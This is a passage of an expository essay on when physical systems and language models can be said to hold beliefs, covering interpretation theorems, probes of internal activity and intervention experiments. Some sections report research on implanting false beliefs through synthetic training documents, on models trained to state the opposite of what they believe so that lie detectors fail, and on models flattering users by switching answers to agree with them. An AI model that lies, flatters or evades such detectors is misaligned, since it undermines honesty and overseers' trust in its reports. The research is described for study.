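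Consider a machine that only stores its last sensor reading, H or T. At each step someone tosses a fair coin out of the machine's sight, and the sensor reports the result correctly with probability *p*. We interpret state H as the belief that the coin shows heads with probability *p*, and state T as the belief that it shows heads with probability 1 − *p*. When the sensor reads H, Bayes' theorem gives

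probability of heads = (½ × *p*) ÷ (½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*)) = *p*

The machine moves into state H, and the map assigns *p* to H, so the interpretation is consistent. The same is true for a reading of T. The machine's previous belief makes no difference because each toss is new.

This calculation works for every value of *p*. If *p* is 0.9, state H means that the coin probably shows heads. If *p* is 0.1, the same state means that it probably shows tails, because the sensor in that model is usually wrong. Someone who took the machine apart and measured everything in it could not tell which interpretation was right.

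The machine's workings exclude some interpretations. If the coin is fair, the two states can't both mean that heads is likely, because the beliefs that follow the two possible readings must average to one half. We also can't interpret the machine as gradually working out whether a coin is biased, because a person doing that would grow more confident with each head, but the machine is in the same state after one H as after fifty.

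Virgo and colleagues describe machines that remember more. One counts the heads and the tails, and we can interpret it as estimating the coin's bias. Another stores only the difference between the two counts, so it is in the same state after a single head as after 501 heads and 500 tails. The longer series is much better evidence that the coin is nearly fair, so this machine can't be estimating the bias in general. But we can interpret it as deciding between two particular biases, such as 60 per cent heads and 40 per cent heads, because that decision depends only on the difference between the counts.

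The rule is fragile because it requires exact agreement with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that once in a million steps the coin machine stores T when the sensor reads H. State T must then represent both the belief that should follow a reading of T and the belief that should follow a reading of H. These are 1 − *p* and *p*, which are equal only if *p* is 0.5, so the only belief the machine can be assigned is that heads and tails are equally likely. An observer can avoid this by counting the faulty storage as part of the sensor, but that changes the boundary of the machine. Virgo and colleagues expect similar rules to exist for approximate reasoning, which real hardware would need.

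We have to look outside the machine to find the value of *p*. If the machine has a real sensor that is right nine times out of ten, the coin shows heads 90 per cent of the time when the machine is in state H, and only *p* = 0.9 matches that frequency. If an engineer swaps two wires in the sensor so that it reports heads as tails, *p* = 0.1 matches instead, although the machine itself hasn't changed. How the machine changes state and which interpretations are consistent are intrinsic facts. Whether state H goes with heads or tails is a relational fact, but not an observer-relative one, because the wiring is the same whoever looks at it.

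Even with the real sensor, more than one interpretation is possible. State H is also correlated with a certain current in the sensor's cable, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whether the belief is about the coin or the current. If dust reduces the sensor's accuracy to 70 per cent, state H might now mean that heads has a probability of 0.7, or it might still mean 0.9 and be mistaken. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong, so they don't require the model to match the real world. They suggest in a footnote that a designer's intention or evolution might single out one interpretation. Following this suggestion, a teleological theorist could say that state H still means 0.9 because the machine's makers designed it for a clean sensor.

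### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to machines that act. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent can't see everything that matters. The observer also supplies a goal, and the machine's actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and that goal. Unlike Dennett, who asked whether treating a system as an agent improves our predictions, Biehl and Virgo assume we already know how the machine works and ask only whether the description is consistent.

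Suppose the coin machine bets on heads in state H and on tails in state T. These are the best bets if *p* is 0.9 and the machine wants to win, and also if *p* is 0.1 and it wants to lose. Its actions therefore don't rule out the reversed belief, because the observer can reverse the goal as well.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a belief that it is in a particular environment, and a signal for success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system has a permissible attribution, because the theorist can choose an environment in which success doesn't depend on what the system does, so all behaviour is equally good.

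McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system still has an attribution if we try to exclude such cases by requiring that no other behaviour would have been as good. We can say that the system believes it will lose any chance of success if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. On this interpretation, a stone lies still because it believes that moving would make success impossible. Only systems that behave randomly have no such attribution, because a random mixture of behaviours can't do better than the best behaviour in the mixture.

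The framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once but can't see whether it already has. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has, in which case pressing a green button would make it succeed again. If it hasn't, it needs to press a red button. The best choice is red, because green works only if the agent has already succeeded. So the agent acts as if it were certain it had not yet succeeded, although it may think it probably has.

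McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to rank attributions, and suspect that one like the stone's would rarely if ever help explain a real agent. Even so, their result means that we can't determine what a system believes just by knowing everything about its behaviour and assuming it is rational. We also need a preference for economical interpretations, as McCarthy and Dennett thought, or facts about the system's insides, history or surroundings.

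### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different claim, that we can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

The theorem starts with the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as acceptable. An agent is a good regulator if some set of these combinations is closed, meaning that once the agent and its environment are in the set, they never leave it. We can then interpret each state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Each belief is a list of possible environment states, without probabilities, and the theorem guarantees that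 these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive.

A heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Temperatures from 19 to 25 are acceptable. One closed group pairs "on" with 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and "off" with 20, 21 and 22. While the heater is on, we can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. When the temperature reaches 22, the heater goes off, and the new belief correctly includes 22.

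Another observer could use a larger closed group, which pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. Under this interpretation, the thermostat's beliefs are vaguer but just as consistent. Virgo and colleagues write that the choice of interpretation map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself". The observer also chooses the agent's goal and the boundary between the agent and its environment.

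They add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. If someone opened a window and the heater could no longer keep the room above 19 degrees, the thermostat would no longer regulate that room well, whatever anyone thought. They also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as comparing all possible choices numerically or treating an organism's own survival as its basic goal. So the theorem shows that the dynamics alone don't select one map, but something else might.

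The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its single, unchanging belief is that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that we should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. We therefore learn less from whether a system can be interpreted as having a model than from how much the attributed beliefs vary with what the system has encountered.

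### Whether capable agents must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at pursuing many different goals, its behaviour determines an accurate model of its environment, and an algorithm can extract that model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent receives goals made up of successive steps, such as visiting one place and then another, sometimes with a choice between two such series. It always acts the same way in the same situation with the same goal. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least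 (1 − *δ*) times a perfect agent's, so *δ* limits how far it can fall short.

To see how the extraction works, suppose that a robot can pull a lever that releases a ball 70 per cent of the time, a figure we don't know. We ask the robot to achieve either of two results in a hundred pulls, more than 20 balls or at most 20, and its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect robot will try for more than 20. We then raise the number and ask again. When the number reaches 70, the robot switches to "at most", because that has become the more likely result. We can infer from the switching point that the probability is about 70 per cent.

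Imperfect agents give less precise answers. If *P* is the true probability of some outcome, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the greatest possible error is about 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.01 when it can handle 5,001. The theorem gives no useful information about agents that pursue only single steps. Richens and colleagues prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no such model, because they can do perfectly well by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely it is to work.

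Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything.

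The word "contain" can mislead here, because the theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, whatever is inside it, even a lookup table like Block's that stored actions instead of replies. Anyone could recover the probabilities from the table, although the table never uses them to work anything out. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown how an agent uses its model, or what it knows about its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to many kinds of system, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as implicitly containing one.

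The theorem doesn't contradict McGregor and colleagues, because it starts from more information. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour and goals together determine a model of the world, just as its behaviour and a model can help reveal its goals. McGregor's theorist knows only the behaviour. If we know that the coin machine's goal is to win, its bets show that it considers heads more likely in state H, and we could find *p* by offering it bets at different odds. If we don't know its goal, the bets fit the reversed belief just as well.

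Much therefore depends on whether there is a fact about which goal an agent has. Competence at many goals helps to settle this. If a robot goes wherever we tell it to, anyone who claims that it is really trying to go somewhere else will need a new explanation for each instruction.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem in which the agent acts well according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. The same algorithm recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. This version is closer to recovering beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

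### Matching networks to algorithms

Researchers can also look for a model inside a network by fitting a probe to its internal activity. Richens and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or partly in both. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be.

They examine causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network works according to a particular algorithm. In one of their examples, a language model has to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on two sentences, one with the giver named first and one with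 the giver named second. From one run, they take the part of the internal activity that supposedly records the giver's position and copy it into the other run. They then check whether the answer changes as it would if the network used the algorithm.

That part is rarely a distinct group of neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. They usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but can't bend them. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that some activity in each layer could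 produce each output.

This resembles Chalmers's lazy machine, for which the right outputs and a complete record of the inputs were enough to run a prime tester. Here the layers of the network provide the record. Chalmers proposed tying each part of the automaton to its own region of the machine, but an unrestricted alignment map avoids this restriction by mixing all the neurons in a layer before dividing them up. Testing what would have happened doesn't help either, because the researchers' interventions already test this.

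Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignment maps on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learned the mango task, but the maps could still match them to the algorithm. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights, so the maps must have been doing much of the computation themselves. The match was poor on test sentences with names not used to fit the map, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names.

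Linear maps followed the largest model's abilities more closely, and came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear maps, but say they can't justify that formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may also learn part of the task. There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Researchers therefore have to either restrict the test to linear maps, which may be wrong, or leave the maps unrestricted, which makes the test meaningless.

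Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, offers a criterion that helps with this choice. He argues that if a system really instantiates a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. He considers how briefly we can state the translation from the physical system to the pattern, rather than how briefly we can describe the pattern itself, as Dennett did.

Searle's wall fails this test. A program that translated the wall's molecules into the states of WordStar would have to list which arrangement of molecules stands for which state, so the program would already contain the whole run of WordStar and the wall would add nothing. The translation can be much shorter for a computer that is actually running WordStar, because a few rules about voltages apply throughout its memory.

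In experiments by Sutter and colleagues on a model with 410 million weights, an alignment map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training. Maps with only one or two layers reached a perfect match later in training, so a simpler translation became possible as the model learned. This change depends on the model and the algorithm, not on the researchers' preferences.

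Millhouse's test leaves some decisions open. The length of a program depends partly on the programming language, which matters little when one translation is vastly longer than another but could matter in close cases. Someone must also decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler translation, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. Simplicity makes no difference in the coin machine, because a program that translates state H as a 0.9 probability of heads is as short as one that translates it as 0.1, so we still have to check how the sensor is wired.

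## Experiments on the internal states of language models

An engineer can find out what the coin machine's state H corresponds to by following the wires to the sensor. A language model's states are harder to trace to the world, but researchers can read and change every number the network computes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this access makes up for some disadvantages. Researchers can't pay a model for good forecasts, which is how economists learn how confident people are, and models share no evolutionary history or culture with the people who interpret them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false.

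### Four standards for a belief

They set four standards that such a state should meet:

- Accuracy: the state mostly marks truths as true on questions that the model ought to get right, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence: the state treats rephrasings alike and gives opposite marks to a sentence and its negation. It also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
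- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job candidates.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers might ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If they shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that uses the state should recommend the newspaper.

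A state can meet only some of these standards. Suppose that part of a network tracks how often the words in a sentence appear together on the internet. It would correctly rank "Paris is the capital of France" above "Paris is the capital of Peru". It would work for sentences about animals as well as cities, and the network would use it to predict text. But it would also give a high score to "Paris is not the capital of France", because the words are nearly the same, so it would measure familiarity rather than belief.

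Accuracy is a limited test because researchers can apply it only to settled questions, where truth often coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't mark both "even" and "odd" as probably true. However, many properties other than belief are also coherent, such as being true in some imaginary world.

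Uniformity depends partly on the researchers' methods, since better ones may reveal a common pattern that simple ones miss. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth differently for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no one could read them all from a single state.

Even when a probe can read a state and an intervention shows that the network uses it, these results don't establish whether the state should be called a belief. The experiments differ most on this question.

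### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of randomly chosen legal moves. The network was not given the board or the rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. The network had not simply memorised games, since its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

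They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which multiplies each number in the network's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, was wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares, while a more flexible probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent. Flexible probes can do much of the computing themselves, as the theorem on unrestricted mappings shows in an extreme form. But the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26 per cent of squares when applied to an untrained network, which suggests that most of the information it used in the trained network came from training.

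Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing its activity until the probe read one square differently, for instance as holding a black disc instead of a white one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves the network missed and illegal moves it predicted. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This last result is especially good evidence because the network could not have remembered which moves follow in positions that never occur.

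Networks compute in successive stages called layers, and this one had eight. The edits worked best when Li and colleagues changed five layers in a row. In one example, after they changed a disc in a single layer, the next layer changed it back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that researchers may be able to read a model of the board from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

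The linear probes had failed largely because of their labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read the board if researchers label each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The finding comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To report colours, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Researchers can also edit the model's representation of the board by shifting its activity along the "mine" and "yours" directions, which are fixed patterns of increase and decrease across the numbers in a layer.

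Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result by training seven language models on the game and recovering the board features with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of the game. A probe fitted to the classic version could change the predicted moves in another version about as well as that version's own probe, although the two probes were only moderately similar. The similarity between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the two representations in the same way.

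The network represents the board state accurately and uses that representation to predict moves. But predicting moves is all the network does, so a belief about the board could guide little else. It is also unclear what the belief would be about, since a program generated the games without a physical board, and different theories of content would give different answers.

### Probes for truth

Early attempts to read beliefs from ordinary language models were less successful. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and looked for an internal state that gave consistent scores to statements and their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained no negations. Adding negated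 sentences to a set of common facts reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

Researchers have since improved on these results. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) reported a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the earlier failure depended more on the model than on the probe, though they counted a probe as successful if it beat chance on negated sentences.

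A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes classified simple statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. In the middle layers, they classified both simple and negated statements well. A possible explanation is that the network has encoded the fact by layer 4 but has not yet applied the "not".

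*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one direction marks truth of every kind. It uses definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgements and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This makes "belief" a doubtful name for what the probes detect, since most people who accept the sentence about Frodo don't think he existed.

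The probes did little better than chance at detecting flattery. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of example, including these, did well on all of them, so the model's internal activity does contain a general direction for truth.

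That direction does best on uniformity, but the model may not use it. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller model's activity along different truth directions and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Most directions specific to one subject improved the odds of the correct answer, by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can detect although the network never uses the mixture itself.

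### Injecting a belief about a traveller

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had language models help a person choose flights. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the person preferred. After a few rounds, the person's choices might suggest that they care about price but not the number of stops. The flights differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, so an ideal reasoner could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each possible set of preferences.

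One experiment compared two versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model, one trained on an ideal Bayesian reasoner's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong, and the other on users' real choices. The Bayes-trained version matched the ideal reasoner's recommendations 84 per cent of the time and the other version 69 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Linear probes on the middle layers of both versions could recover approximately what the ideal reasoner would believe about the user, more accurately in the Bayes-trained version.

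To test whether the models used this information, Tsvilodub and colleagues collected 500 conversations that should have produced the strongest belief in a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights. They averaged the model's activity over these conversations, then mixed that average in equal parts with the model's activity in new conversations, just after the model had learned the user's fourth choice. They did this across eight successive layers and 33 tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes.

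The injected belief should change the recommendation in some conversations but not in others. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so a model that ignored the injection would score about 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52. A random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect, so the Bayes-trained model's recommendations depended on the content of the injection.

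Probes could still read the belief in the Bayes-trained model's upper layers, but injecting a different belief there had no effect on the recommendation. Perhaps the network had already used the belief in earlier layers.

The other model seems to have failed to use information it had. Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best recommendations directly from the beliefs that the probes read from each model. Using these recommendations would have raised the other model's agreement with the ideal reasoner from 69 to 78 per cent, but the Bayes-trained model's only from 84 to 86. The score of 0.52 is weaker evidence of this failure. The edit may have missed the places where the other model uses its beliefs, since even in the Bayes-trained model, changing a single layer at a single token had no effect.

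Injecting the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised that model's score to 0.61, and doing the reverse lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61. So the two models differ both in what they represent about the user and in how they use that information.

The Bayes-trained model's state is a good candidate for a belief. It responds to evidence, hardly depends on the order of that evidence, and guides choices roughly as it should. Its main weakness is that the experiment covers only flights, so it does not show whether the same state would lead the model to suggest a cheap hotel.

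### Amplifying the answer a model did not give

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied general-purpose models faced with conflicting answers. In one prompt, they attributed to Encyclopedia Britannica the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. To measure how strongly a model's activity encoded each city as it reasoned, they copied the activity from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the output mentioned Paris or New York, and repeated this for many points and layers.

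A city's dominance is the share of these checks in which it appeared. For plain factual questions in Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, the correct answer's dominance exceeded the false answer's by a median of 0.61. Mentioning the false answer in passing, as in "New York is a city", reduced this lead to 0.49, and asserting it as the answer reduced the lead to 0.21. In Gemma 3, the same assertion gave the false answer the higher dominance.

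Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened by taking activity that carried the answer a model had not chosen and adding it repeatedly to the rest of the model's reasoning. The gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This measure counts even tiny shifts, but they report that the intervention could also change the final answer.

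The experiment supports the claim that models use these representations, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word "belief" in an unusual way. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to the input and guides what the model does, even if the model does not hold it to be true. By that definition, a juror who is influenced by an alibi but thinks it false still has a belief corresponding to the alibi. To show that a model believes, in the ordinary sense, that New York is the capital, researchers would have to distinguish accepting the claim from merely considering it.

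The models could also report something about these states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed each model thirty questions labelled with low, medium or high dominance and asked it to label new ones. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and each predicted its own levels better than the other model's. When the researchers injected activity carrying the false answer, Gemma labelled its dominance as high in 47 per cent of cases instead of 17. The reports therefore depended partly on the internal state, not just on the question's wording.

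### What an agent represents, reports and does

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text. It had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 moves, they used probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether it had opened the door. For some of the moves, they also asked the model about the maze in separate runs.

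In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then tried to move in that direction. More generally, changes of plan rarely followed from corrected reports. In the reasoning examined most closely, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer about the current state of the maze switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

Okcu and colleagues then estimated from the model's moves how much it valued being in each position, and used this to calculate how far each move fell short of the best move, given the beliefs the probes had decoded. The average shortfall was 0.467 when they made the model answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes found its exact position in only 13.1 per cent of cases after reasoning, down from 34.8 per cent. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better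 without making those beliefs more precise.

This result depends heavily on the estimated values, which predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it. Guessing among four directions would predict 25 per cent. If the estimates are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on a belief. The values were also estimated separately for the two stages, so some of the improvement may come from the better fit after reasoning.

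Okcu and colleagues changed the model's preferred move far more often by editing its written reasoning than by editing its internal activity. Adding a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct changed the preferred move in every case where the model was least committed, and in 62.5 per cent of those where it was most committed. At a place where a probe could read how settled the choice was, pushing the internal activity towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push. The edits targeted the choice of move, so they don't show whether the model used its beliefs about the maze.

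Part of the explanation may be that the model can reread its written reasoning at every step and use it to restore what an edit has changed. If so, a belief about the maze may belong to the network and the text it has written together. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" only as a name for what they measured, and note that a probe does not directly show what a model believes.

### Facts implanted by training

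Researchers usually have to infer what a model believes before they can test how the belief works. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to create false beliefs, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested three methods on Llama 3.3: putting the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and training the model further on 40,000 documents mixed with ordinary web pages. A language model wrote these documents, which included articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true.

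The prompted and the further-trained models both used the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models with edited weights rarely did. Slocum and colleagues then told the models that their training had included something false and to reason from first principles. The prompted model often gave up the claim, but the further-trained one usually kept it. Another model, trained in the same way to reason at length, recalled the common advice of 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F.

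Training worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance used this law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law. It seems wrong to say simply that this model believes the law or that it doesn't.

Slocum and colleagues also applied a standard truth probe, which usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false in both the prompted and the trained models. Since the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, the probe's result is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a belief.

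They therefore devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained each probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

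If the probe flags a claim, that does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Nor can the probe prove belief when it leaves a claim unflagged, because it compares internal states without testing what they do. The strongest cases for belief are the plausible claims that the model also used in its work and maintained when challenged.

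Smith and colleagues object to using such models to check whether a lie detector works, because the models' makers know what they tried to implant but can't assume that the training succeeded. Checking whether it did requires essentially the same methods as finding out what any other model believes.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built thirteen models to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified those beliefs using the models' written reasoning and behaviour on other tasks. Detectors that read internal activity did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in writing. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

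### What the researcher chooses

In every experiment of this kind, the researcher first decides what to look for, what kind of probe to use and where in the network to apply it.

| Experiment | Labels | Probe and place | What then depended on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, Li and colleagues | Black, white or empty | Flexible probe, best after layer 7 of 8 | Which moves it predicted after an edit |
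| Truth, Ying and colleagues | True or false, honest or not | Linear probe, layer 33, average over the answer's tokens | Which kinds of truth shared a direction |
| Flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues | An ideal reasoner's probabilities | Linear probes in every layer, main injection in layers 18–25 | Whether recommendations changed as they should |
| Conflicting answers, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Two candidate answers | The model's own descriptions, layers 54–73 in Llama | Which answer gained |
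| Maze, Okcu and colleagues | Actual position, key and door | Linear for key and door, flexible for position, layers 7, 15 and 23 | How far moves fitted the decoded state |
| Implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues | True or false | Linear probe, layer 35 in the larger model | Whether the false claim looked true |

These choices limit what an experiment can find. Labelling discs by colour made the Othello model's representation of the board look more complicated than it was, and a probe in an early layer can get negations backwards. Ying and colleagues picked the layer where their probes transferred best between subjects, which is reasonable, but means that their result describes the best layer rather than a typical one. Labels that record the facts can also hide a model's consistent mistakes. If the maze model had always been wrong about its position in the same way, a probe trained on the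 true position could have learned to correct the mistake.

Researchers' choices don't make the results observer-relative. Anyone can label a pattern of activity "prefers cheap flights", but the label doesn't affect whether the model recommends cheaper flights when that pattern grows stronger.

### Map users and mapmakers

When an experiment clearly shows that a network uses an accurate representation, people may credit the network with more than that. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can work out the shortest route between any two places, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports about a different network of paths between the same six places, which state whether a path connects each of the fifteen pairs. One system draws a new map, but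 the other keeps its old one because it has no procedure for making maps.

Both systems answer every question about the original map correctly, so no such question could have revealed this difference. With a thousand more maps, the second system would have far more knowledge but still be unable to make a map of its own.

How a system can learn also matters. In another of Wu's examples, a rule about a device's parts determines its category. A system might be able to adopt any new rule stated in full but unable to infer the rule from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits them.

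Wu applies this distinction to the Othello network. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the experiment as evidence that language models build models of the world and, to some extent, understand it. Wu accepts that the network has a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But this does not show that the trained network could learn another game from examples, choose moves that would reveal an unfamiliar rule, or remember a new game after a reset. The network and the training procedure together produced the representation of the board, and the procedure no longer runs once the weights are fixed.

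Wu claims only that each of these abilities needs its own evidence, not that the network lacks them. The flight experiment supplies some evidence of this kind. Within a few rounds, the Bayes-trained model forms a fairly accurate representation of a new user's preferences from the user's choices, without a description. But its training prepared it for users who care about the same four features of a flight. Researchers would have to test it on users who care about a fifth, such as the airline, to find out whether it could discover that preference.

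## Studies of outward behaviour and of the people who interpret it

Most people who use a language model see its answers but not its internal activity. In the kidney disease study, Smolin and Wilder also worked from answers alone. They inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Besides the patients, Smolin and Wilder used games of Werewolf and social science experiments. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. Each model read part of a game played by other language models, seeing only the information available to one innocent player, and judged whether another player was a werewolf. For the social science experiments, each model read what two groups of people had seen and judged whether the first group's average answer to a survey question would be higher.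 In one experiment, people read a news story about either rising share prices or a mobile phone network, then said whether blue-collar workers had become better off in the past year.

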